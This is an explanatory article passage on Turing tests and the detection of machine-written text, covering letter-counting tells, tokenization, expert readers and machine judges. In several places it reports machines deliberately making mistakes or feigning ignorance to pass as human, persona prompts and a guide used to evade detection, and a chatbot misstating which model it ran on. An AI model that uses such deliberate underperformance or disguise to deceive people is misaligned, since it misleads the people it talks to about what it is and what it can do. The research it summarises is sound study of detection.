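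An ordinary Turing test gives the judge no such advantage. The human witness is a stranger who could have almost any biography, so the machine can invent one. To imitate a particular person, the machine has to give answers that match facts the judge may already know.

### A bet on two-hour interviews

The longest interviews anyone has agreed on are in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor bets Kurzweil that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

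The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for three judges, three human witnesses and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four for two hours by text, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviewing. The witnesses may invent a life story. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges and the human witnesses. The judges must not know the human witnesses personally or by reputation, so that prior knowledge of them cannot help.

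To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three people.

If there are no ties, the second condition requires the computer to come first or second out of four. A machine that seemed exactly as human as the people would do this in only half of all trials, although ties would improve its chances. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee may have to decide.

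No experiment so far has come close to these conditions. The Finnish games were long, but a judge who asks five questions in an hour learns much less than one who spends two hours questioning a single witness. The committee could also choose judges who know how language models fail, and the rules don't ban difficult questions. But the judges don't have to be experts, and three people who make small talk for two hours might do no better than the students in San Diego.

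GPT-5.2 is the newest model tested in these untimed games. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published an untimed test of them.

The bet is still open. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether a computer would pass under these rules. By October 2025, 525 forecasters had answered, and their combined estimate was 85%. On a related question about a long test with well-informed judges who try hard to expose the machine, the median forecast for a machine passing was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. These forecasts were made before the Finnish experiment and GPT-5.2.

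The final session is due in 2029, but under the rules of the wager Kurzweil can call for an earlier one if he provides or raises the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two of these early sessions.

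## One question to expose a machine: counting letters and other odd tasks

A judge would not need two hours if there were one question that nearly every person could answer and nearly every machine got wrong. The few San Diego judges who typed random characters at a witness were trying a rough version of this. In 2023, a wrong count of the letters in a jumbled string was a good tell, meaning a feature of an answer that shows a machine wrote it. The best models now get most easy questions right, and most people would also fail some of the tasks that smaller models still fail.

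### The FLAIR questions

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to protect services such as customer helplines, which somebody could swamp with bots. The method, called FLAIR, asks one question in the conversation and checks the answer. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs for this purpose, small tests such as reading distorted letters, but many of these need pictures and so don't suit a text-only chat.

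Most of their questions are easy for people but were hard for the models of the time. One asks how many times "t" occurs in "eeooeotetto". The answer is 3, but GPT-3.5 answered 4.

Another asks the witness to spell "peach" with m in place of p, a in place of e, n in place of a, g in place of c and o in place of h. The rules apply only to the original letters, so the answer is "mango". Someone who applied the rules one at a time to the whole word would turn the e into an a, then turn that a into an n, and finish with "mnngo". GPT-3.5 answered "mnong", which has the same letters as "mnngo" in a different order, though this may be a coincidence.

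In random editing, the witness might have to remove two 1s at random from 0110010011 and give three different results. Each result should have eight digits, but two of GPT-3.5's had nine, and the third was missing a 0. In the searching task, the witness counts the islands in a seven-by-seven grid where some of the squares are land.

The last group uses pictures made of typed characters, known as ASCII art. Wang and colleagues converted images of cats, apples and other things into 64 rows of 64 symbols. The witness had to pick out the pictures of a particular thing, turn pictures the right way up, or decide which of four fragments came from a given picture.

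Other questions are easy for models but hard for people. An interrogator can ask for a long list, such as the capitals of all the US states, for an obscure fact, such as the weight of the world's heaviest lemon, or for the product of two four-digit numbers. A witness who answers correctly within seconds is probably a machine.

Ten people answered ten questions of each type. They had 10 seconds per question, or 30 seconds for random editing and the pictures. The models answered five sets of 100 questions, and the table gives the median share of right answers.

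| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | GPT-4 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 100% | 15% | 21% | 33% | 100% |
| Substituting letters | 100% | 6% | 8% | 56% | 100% |
| Random editing | 100% | 2% | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| Counting islands | 100% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 100% |
| Pictures: picking out a thing | 100% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Pictures: turning upright | 97% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
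| Pictures: matching a fragment | 94% | 26% | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| Lists and obscure facts | 6% | 99% | 99% | 99% | not tested |
| Multiplication | 2% | 98% | 99% | 99% | not tested |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a short computer program for the problem, ran the program and marked its output.

Without such help, the models' scores were often close to those expected from guessing. Each fragment question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the counting test, each string was 30 characters long and contained the chosen letter between 10 and 20 times, so guessing within that range would be right about 9% of the time.

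The human scores are less reliable than they look, because they come from only ten people, none over 50, who knew they were taking part in a study. The 2% for multiplication is also a poor measure of what people can do. Wang and colleagues accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, so rounding the numbers first is accurate enough. For 4,812 × 3,977, a person can multiply 5,000 by 4,000 and answer 20 million, which is only 4.5% too high. Participants often answered "I don't know" instead of estimating.

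### Why models miscount

A language model receives tokens instead of separate letters, each as a number from a fixed vocabulary. As Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show, GPT-4 divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model has to recall how many each chunk contains and add them up:

1 (in "str") + 0 (in "aw") + 2 (in "berry") = 3.

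Someone who had learnt English entirely by ear would have a similar problem counting the r's in the word. A wrong answer would reveal how they had learnt the language but little about how well they reason.

A model that reads text as tokens could still, in principle, count letters exactly. Boman (2026) proves in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that adding up the letter counts of the tokens always gives the right total, because every letter belongs to exactly one token. The vocabulary is also finite, so a model could store the letter counts for every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a table covering 26 letters would need about 2.6 million numbers, far fewer than LLaMa-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters.

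Tokens make letter-counting errors likely because the model has to learn each token's spelling indirectly, and people rarely write down how many r's there are in "berry". Capitals, spaces and punctuation also change how a word splits. Rabe and colleagues list variants of "strawberry" that involve 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling of each one.

They tested this explanation by training pairs of small models on the same text, giving one model in each pair extra information about the letters in every token. On a spelling test, the extra information raised the larger model's score for counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and its count of the r's in "strawberry" changed from 2 to the correct 3. So the lack of information about letters is part of the problem. But the improved model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, and neither version could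 spell any words backwards.

A model may also have the right count and fail to use it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave 10,000 counting questions, each with the answer 1, 2 or 3, to models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as guessing. Datta and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the count from the numbers inside each model as it processed the word. In most stages of processing, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. In the last few stages, some components lowered the probability of the right answer and favoured a stock one, and one model nearly always answered "1".

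The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model had worked out the answer in any useful sense, since a program can contain information that the rest of it can't use. These models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Still, the result suggests that recalling the letters is not always the hardest step.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that tokens matter. It tested eight open models, which anyone can download, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to count the characters in a word. When they answered without reasoning first, they were right for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but for only 46.2% of words split into six or more. Gemma4-31B, for example, split "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 letters instead of ten.

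Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length alone could explain some of that fall. Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. If models simply did badly with unfamiliar text, the random strings should have been harder. Most comparisons across all the tasks showed no clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. Random letters rarely form common chunks, so the models receive them in shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English.

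Reasoning step by step also helps, because when a model writes out s, t, r, a, w and so on, each letter can become its own token. The model can then count the letters one by one. It can still misspell the word or lose count, which may be why GPT-4 reached only 33% on FLAIR's long strings.

### Letter questions today

Most of the larger models in SyntaxBench do well on simple tasks. Larni and colleagues looked at four: giving a string's length, saying whether it contains a certain letter, recognising palindromes and choosing the longest of several strings. After seeing four worked examples, models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or higher in 25 of 32 cases. In one model family, accuracy on string length rose from 70% to 88% to 96% as the number of parameters grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion.

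Reasoning before answering did not always improve the results. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly in 95% of cases when it answered directly, but in 89% when it reasoned first.

In one task that remains almost unsolved, the model has to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got this right 6.75% of the time, and none of the others reached 1%.

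This task shows a real limit of these models, but it doesn't help a judge expose one. The English texts averaged about 2,100 characters. At three characters a second, a person would need almost six minutes to count to the thousandth character and would quite likely lose their place. A human witness would probably refuse, while a model that can run code could find the answer with one line.

SyntaxBench did not include the largest commercial models, but Rabe and colleagues tried some of them by hand on 16 November 2025. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 could answer the plain "strawberry" question but failed on slight variations. Gemini miscounted when the question added an extra r to the word and a confusing parenthesis. Made-up and misspelt words also caused mistakes. Rabe and colleagues say that such examples were easy to find, but a few hand-picked failures can't show how often the models went wrong.

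The voice version of ChatGPT made a similar mistake in a viral video from September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it told a content creator known as Husk that "seventeen" has three e's, when the word has four. It spelt the word out letter by letter and repeated the wrong total. Because it had already listed the letters, tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The program also told Husk it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said the voice service used an older model. That model could pass difficult questions to a stronger one but did not do so here.

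Newer models do much better on elementary questions in general. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 119 models on 137 questions about the foundations of early literacy. GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model, scored 99.27%, with only one wrong answer. Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, scored 27%.

The best evidence on the strongest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind study released in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find simple and that a model would surprise us by failing. They sorted the questions into groups of four similar ones and tested 18 models. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a group. The highest score by this stricter standard was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes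 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

A judge who asked one of these questions would therefore see a top model answer wrongly only 2% to 4% of the time. Asking several similar questions would improve the odds somewhat. But 73% of the wrong answers in the whole study involved vision, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. A judge in a Turing test can't send photographs, so the chance of catching such a model by text alone is probably lower.

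Nobody seems to have repeated FLAIR's own questions on these models, with or without code.

### Pictures made of characters

Pictures made of text characters stayed difficult for longer than letter counting did. Even when it could use code, GPT-4 solved none of FLAIR's picture tasks, because it couldn't write a program that recognised a cat.

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, April 2026) tested a version in which the characters form large letters and digits. Each picture spelt out a random string of 7 to 15 of these, in one of more than 50 styles, and the model had to read the whole string. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models all scored 0% when they received the picture as text. When they received it as an image, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.16% and the other five scored 0%. The 0.16% doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers for either of the sample sizes Chong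 mentions, 250 and 500.

Chong suggests that tokens are again partly responsible. A person sees the picture as a grid, with the pieces of a vertical line one above the other. The model receives the rows one after another, so those pieces are far apart, and each may belong to a different token depending on the symbols next to it.

The scores of zero understate how much the models could read. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39% with text and 55% with images on a measure of how similar its string was to the right one. A model that read each character correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 11 characters right only about once in 700 attempts, and would succeed more often with shorter strings.

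Chong also did not measure how well people do, though the examples look easy enough. Chong does not expect the weakness to last, since there is no obvious reason developers couldn't train a model to read such pictures.

*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, a 2026 experiment with simple diagrams, also supports that expectation. Most models answered questions about the positions of objects more accurately from a diagram made of characters than from a description in words, though they were much worse at drawing such diagrams than at reading them. Reading a few labelled positions is far easier than recognising a letter built from dozens of slashes, but the result shows that models can use the layout of typed text.

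Such pictures also use many characters. One of FLAIR's has 4,096, but the San Diego judges could send at most 300 per message.

### Walking to the car wash

A newer question is about a trip to a car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts how a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. According to *BrainBench* (2026), the company Opper AI later put a similar question to 53 models, and most gave the same wrong answer.

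The likely cause is that the question mentions a short distance, and the usual advice for short distances is to walk. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the models respond to the number in the question and overlook the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. This failure is stronger evidence against a model's intelligence than a miscounted letter, because the model has all the information it needs and still draws the wrong conclusion.

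But the result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and none of 20 with another.

This could matter in a Turing test, where a machine witness usually has a long persona prompt. A model that answers the question perfectly without the prompt might fail while playing an introverted student. But the persona's writer can also try the well-known trick questions beforehand and revise the prompt until the model passes.

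### How a tell wears out

Developers can train a model on any question that becomes famous. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues found replies suggesting that developers had trained recent models specifically on the "strawberry" question. This would explain why those models could answer it but still miscounted the letters in a misspelt version. Wang and colleagues put their whole question set online, while Google DeepMind released only about a fifth of its exam.

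Making up a new string for every witness prevents a model from memorising the answer, but developers can still train it on that type of question. A program that generates and marks letter-counting puzzles can also supply them with millions of solved examples. Chong counts this among the lasting problems of CAPTCHAs, because a test has to be easy to produce and mark if websites are to use it widely, and that makes it easy to train on.

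A model can also use a tool or take more time. FLAIR reports that using code raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 100% on counting and from 7% to 100% on islands. A person had to tell GPT-4 to write the program, but an operator can include that instruction in the prompt. The judge can ask for an answer without explanation, as Wang and colleagues did, but many current models reason before they reply and don't show their working. A pause of a few seconds wouldn't look suspicious, because people also need time to count.

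Chong argues that slow, costly answers might still deter somebody who runs thousands of bots, though this is of little use to a judge questioning a single witness. One model in the character-picture test took an average of 84 seconds per picture.

A machine can defeat the reverse questions more simply, by pretending not to know the answer. Turing had already suggested that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In FLAIR's test, people failed 94% of the questions about lists and obscure facts. A model that claims ignorance every time is therefore only 1/0.94, or about 1.06, times as likely as a person to fail such a question, so a failure barely helps the judge tell them apart.

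Pretending works much less well for the other questions. Everyone in the study could count the letters, so a witness who claims they can't would stand out. The machine needs real ability to pass those questions, but a good persona prompt is enough for the reverse ones.

Pretending is not a problem when the aim is to be recognised as a machine. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test meant to restrict services to AI agents. The test asks questions about a dense technical text and allows too little time for a person to read it. A person can't fake that speed, though they could get a model to answer for them.

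Finally, people don't always cooperate. They misread questions, make jokes or refuse tasks that feel like homework, and many players of AI21's online game pretended to be bots for fun. Chong notes that some tests are also unsuitable for children, older people or people with disabilities. For example, a blind person using a screen reader is unlikely to recognise a cat drawn in 64 lines of punctuation. Researchers who plant trap questions in online surveys also have to allow for honest mistakes.

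Some tells seem to last much longer than others. The plain "strawberry" question worked for about two years. The models in FLAIR failed on character pictures, and those Chong tested in 2026 still did. The car-wash question was only a few weeks old when someone found a prompt that made one model answer it correctly every time, though other prompts still produced the mistake.

### What one wrong answer is worth

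How much a judge learns from a wrong answer depends on how often machines and people each give one, and on how common machines are. On FLAIR's fragment task, for example, GPT-4 was wrong 75% of the time and people 6%.

Suppose that a witness is equally likely to be GPT-4 or a person, and gets the question wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is the machine is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.93.

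On a helpline, machines might be much rarer. If 100 of 1,000 callers are machines, 75 of the machines will fail the question, but so will 54 of the 900 people. Only 58% of the callers who fail will be machines, and a company that hung up on everyone who failed would lose 54 real customers.

Now suppose a newer model is right 97% of the time, roughly what the best models score on Google DeepMind's easy questions. Nobody has reported such a score on the fragment task. Three of the 100 machines would fail, along with the same 54 people, so about 95% of the callers who failed would be human. Even with equal numbers of machines and people, a wrong answer would suggest a person, because people would make twice as many mistakes.

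A three-party test changes in the same way. Suppose the judge asks both witnesses the question. If only one gets it wrong, the judge names that one as the machine; otherwise, the judge tosses a coin. Against GPT-4 in 2023, the judge would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than the judges who made small talk with GPT-4.5 in San Diego. Against a model that answers correctly 97% of the time, the judge would be right about 49% of the time, slightly less often than by tossing a coin in every game.

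## Is the difference in the text? Human and machine judges of the same words

A judge can fail to identify a machine either because its text contains no clues that distinguish it from a person's, or because the judge overlooks or misreads the clues. Only in the second case could another judge do better than guessing from the same text. *Beyond pass or fail*, by Qiwei Zhao and colleagues, calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. An ordinary Turing test can't distinguish them because it records only the verdict. Researchers can distinguish them by giving the same text to several kinds of judge, and their results suggest that people miss many of the clues.

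### Two answers to the same story

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read short scenes involving lies, irony or misunderstandings and explain what a character is thinking or doing. They collected answers to eight stories from people and from GPT-4, and later from a new group of people and from GPT-5. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that faulty reasoning could not reveal the author. They then paired each answer from a model with a person's answer to the same story, making 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

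The judges were 3,824 native English speakers. Each read one story with one pair of answers and gave a single verdict. Half had to pick the answer a person wrote, and the other half had to pick the answer an AI wrote. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers. The models had not been told to imitate a person when they wrote, so the experiment tested their ordinary style.

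To find out whether the answers contained clues, the team measured 12 features of each one, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. A simple statistical model then learned how to weight these features to predict which answer was the person's. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's were about as long as people's, but they had denser punctuation and typos were still rare.

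The clues were therefore in the text, for both models. But the statistical model had an advantage over the human judges, because it learned from labelled examples while each person saw one pair and got no feedback. Its accuracy applies only to answers of this kind, and other writing may be harder to sort.

### What d′ measures

Zhao and colleagues report the judges' performance as d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well judges tell two things apart, regardless of any habit of favouring one response. Here the habit might be saying "first" too often. Take the judges who had to find the AI's answer. The hit rate H is the share who said "first" when the AI's answer came first, and the false-alarm rate F is the share who said "first" when it came second. Then

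d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67. Judges who guess have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so their d′ is 0. If 75% say "first" when they should and 25% say it when they shouldn't, d′ is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35.

More generally, if judges are right with probability p in both orders, d′ is 2z(p). Many researchers divide this by √2 when judges compare two items, but Zhao and colleagues don't. A reader who assumed they did would take a d′ of 1.36 to mean that judges were right 83% of the time instead of 75%.

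| Task | People judging GPT-4 pairs | People judging GPT-5 pairs | GPT-5 judging GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 (about 75% right) | 0.77 (65%) | 2.09 (85%) |
| Pick the person's answer | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages are approximate, and GPT-5's are probably too low. The team calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from only four judgements in each order. A hit rate of 100% would make z infinite, so they applied a standard correction. With so few judgements, this correction gives even a perfect judge a d′ of about 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right closer to 90% of the time.

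People scored low on the GPT-5 pairs mostly because they missed distinguishing information in the answers, since the statistical model reached 92.5% using the same answers. GPT-5's text was also somewhat harder to classify than the older model's, which may explain part of the drop in people's scores from 75% to 65%.

People did better when asked to pick the AI's answer from a pair than when asked to pick the person's, although the two tasks are logically the same. Judges in the usual three-party test are told to name the human, which was the harder instruction here.

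GPT-4 was a poor judge because it tended to choose the longer answer, regardless of which author it was asked to find. This helped it pick the AI's answer, but when it had to pick the person's, its d′ was −1.11, far worse than guessing.

### Outdated rules and unreliable reasons

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the judges' choices to work out which features they relied on. They compared the model's weights with those that best identified the author, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). On the GPT-5 pairs, GPT-5 as judge scored 0.92. People scored 0.62 when they looked for the AI's answer and 0.35 when they looked for the person's.

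People still treated length as a sign of a machine, which had worked well for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. They made little use of typos and punctuation, which did work. Frequent chatbot users partly corrected for this when looking for the AI's answer, and were more accurate. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial grammar made a similar mistake.

The judges also had to explain their choices. GPT-5 often named features that predicted its verdicts but got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail and readability as signs of an AI, although in its choices it treated both as signs of a person. The match between its reasons and its choices was only 0.30 on the same scale from −1 to 1. People's explanations fitted their choices better. A teacher who asked GPT-5 why an essay looked machine-written might therefore get a correct verdict but reasons that had little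 to do with how GPT-5 reached it.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that language models have no general advantage in recognising their own writing, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 did well because it recognised its own style. In the study, 15 models each wrote 1,000 texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, and each then judged all 15,000 along with 1,000 texts by people. Some models were better at recognising their own writing than other models' writing, while others were worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, averaged 99.2% but scored only 94.2% when the machine texts were its own.

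Accuracy depended much more on the judge's generation than on the writer's. Judges from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time, those from later in 2024 and 2025 about 60%, and those from 2026 about 94%. The oldest judges accepted more than 80% of machine texts as human. The middle group caught more machine texts but mistook 36.5% of the human texts for machine-written, compared with 3.6% for the newest group. The human texts came from a public collection, so the newest judges may have seen some of them in training, which could make those texts easier to recognise.

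The models also interpreted the same clues in opposite ways. DeepSeek-V3 cited the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text on medical malpractice as evidence of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited the text's predictable transitions and uniform tone as evidence of a machine.

### Machine judges and the San Diego games

In the five-minute San Diego games, unlike in any of these texts, the machines were trying to pass as people in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from those games. Each pair came from a single game, and the program had to say which witness was human.

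| Judge | All pairs | Machine had a persona prompt | Machine had no persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 93.4% |
| People | 54.6% | 39.9% | 68.5% |

The last column includes ELIZA. The human figures appear to come from the original judges, who could choose their own questions. The language models could only read the resulting conversations and still did much better, so the original judges must have missed clues in them.

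Persona prompts made the task far harder for the language models, though. They identified nearly every machine that had no persona, but were right less than 60% of the time when the machine had one. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on 271 pairs is about 53% to 65%, so it could still detect some difference, but not reliably.

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, did best overall. It was right for 89.4% of pairs when given only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt made little difference to its accuracy. It did worst on ELIZA, which it identified in only 59% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA's replies don't have the statistical patterns of text from a modern language model, but they are often absurd, which a language model can recognise from their meaning.

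The 89.4% depends on having a pair to compare. When GPTZero labeled one dialogue at a time, its accuracy was 77.4%. With two dialogues, it only has to give the human one a higher score, even if it would label both as machine-written when judged separately. Suppose the scores for human and machine dialogues form two bell curves of equal width. A detector that labels 77.4% of single dialogues correctly, using the best possible cut-off, would then rank about 86% of pairs correctly. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from pairs being easier to judge.

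Simple measurements didn't work as well on these chats as on the story answers. A program that learned from how often witnesses used particular words was right only 47% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a small language model trained on the transcripts. The clues seem to be in how the words fit together. The persona prompt may even have added some by telling the models never to end a sentence with a full stop or use apostrophes in contractions, since people who type casually are usually less consistent.

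Hager and colleagues note that the best judges are newer models than the witnesses, so their training data may include text from the witnesses. The transcripts also contain only one kind of persona. A newer witness with a different persona could produce quite different results.

### Reading without asking questions

People often come across machine text in conversations between others, where they can't ask questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, studied this with 500 transcripts from the 2023 website games. 109 students each judged 50 transcripts. The original judges had been right in 64.8% of these games, but the students were right only 48.6% of the time.

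The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real people. The original judges had judged it human about half the time in the same games. The students still recognised ELIZA as a machine in 85% of cases, so they weren't calling everything human.

The loss of live questioning is a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Rathi and colleagues point out that the original judges came from social media and the readers were students. The readers also couldn't see how long each reply took. They were less accurate on longer transcripts, perhaps because the original judges had ended conversations early when something gave the witness away.

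GPT-4 was an even worse reader in 2024 and was right 36% of the time. It judged real people to be human only 35% of the time, but the best GPT-4 witness 71% of the time. Inverse Turing Bench shows part of the change since then, with GPT-4 scoring 48% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 78% on the same transcripts.

Readers did a little better with discussions from Reddit. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real threads about subjects such as food, sport and relationships and had a language model replace every comment. They kept the user names and the order of replies, and told the model roughly how many words each comment should have. They then showed 203 readers the real and artificial threads side by side. Over 1,205 verdicts, the readers picked the real thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the comments and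 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had.

Neither model had a persona prompt, so a more careful imitation might have done better. Showing readers more of a thread didn't clearly help them. They were significantly more accurate with eight comments than with one, but not with 16.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked readers how they had recognised the machine-written comments, and analysed the replies of the 58 most successful. Most mentioned style, such as excessive formality or politeness. About one in seven mentioned length, although the researchers had tried to make the comments equally long. The researchers suggest that the models' comments may have seemed wordy because they conveyed less in the same number of words.

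Ordinary readers seem to do no better than chance at telling machine-written news articles from human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human and machine text. Professional readers don't necessarily do much better. In one experiment described in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts written in the style of German theses.

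The texts may still have contained clues that the lecturers and news readers missed, as Zhao's judges did. Some practised readers do find such clues.

### Readers with practice

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, assembled five readers who were good at recognising machine-written articles. The readers judged 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60, with no training or feedback. Half the articles came from publications such as *Scientific American* and *The New York Times*, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The readers' majority verdict was wrong for only one of the 300 articles.

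The way the researchers found these readers does not quite support their paper's title, which suggests that frequent use of ChatGPT is enough to make someone a good judge. Five people judged the first batch. Four, who rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, did little better than guess. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost always right. The researchers then recruited ten more people with experience editing such text and tested them on five especially difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full batch.

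Six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify, though some of them might have done well on easier articles. The study shows how good the best readers can be, which was its aim, but it is weaker evidence about frequent users in general. The selection also inflates the five readers' scores on the first batch, since four of them had to do well on it to qualify, but it can't explain their success on the other 240 articles.

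Voting also helped, an advantage that a teacher reading an essay alone doesn't have. Individually, the five readers caught an average of 87% of the machine-written articles. If five readers each catch 87% and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will catch about 98%.

After each verdict, the readers wrote a paragraph explaining it. Russell and colleagues sorted the explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned.

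| Clue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only ... but also", and lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | Almost no mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | Safe, predictable writing with little humour |
| Quotations | 22% | Experts who all speak as formally as the article itself |
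| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The unpractised readers looked at some of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the practised readers knew which words the models overused. They also expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, although people make more. The practised readers didn't all notice the same things either, and only one saw that the invented people in the articles were often called Emily or Sarah. One or both names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

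Clues of this kind can stop working when a new model appears. One of the five readers caught all 30 articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only five of 30 by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both often. The other four still caught at least 90% of o1-Pro's articles.

Russell and colleagues then compiled the readers' own advice into a guide and told o1-Pro to write articles that a reader following it would not recognize as machine-written. The reader who had trusted slang now missed all 30. Of the other four, one still caught every article and the rest caught between 87% and 93%. They noticed habits that the guide had evidently left out, such as giving people titles like "Dr." much more often than journalists do.

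These disguised articles were much harder for software to detect. As a judge, GPT-4o caught at most two of the 30, even with the guide. GPTZero had caught every GPT-4o article but caught only 14 of these. It may therefore not resist every disguise as well as it resisted the San Diego persona, though the company has probably changed the product since early 2025.

Experience with chatbots has had mixed effects in other experiments. It helped Zhao's judges in one of their two tasks, made no consistent difference in the San Diego games, and had no clear effect on Rathi's readers. Asking a chatbot for a recipe probably teaches people little about its prose. Editors who spend hours correcting that prose have more reason to notice its recurring words and sentence patterns.

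### What typing hides

Machines are much easier to recognise when they speak. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud. Volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with the systems, sometimes first telling them to play a human role or sound more like a person. Other people listened to the recordings online and said whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. In 2,968 judgements, they took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

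The recordings probably made the machines harder to tell from people. Li and colleagues removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't yet imitate.

People also rated the conversations on 18 qualities. The systems came close to humans in remembering what had been said and in replying logically. They scored poorly on rhythm, stress and emotion, and lacked the breaths and "ums" of ordinary speech. A typed transcript leaves out most of these features.

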